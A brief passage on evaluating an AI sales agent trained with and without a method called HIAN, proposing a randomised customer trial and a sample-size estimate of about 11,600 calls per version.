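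The company could randomly assign customers to versions of the sales agent trained with and without HIAN, then count signed contracts, cancellations and complaints. At a conversion rate of about 23%, it would need roughly 11,600 calls per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.56 percentage points. It would need more calls to compare several training runs of each version.
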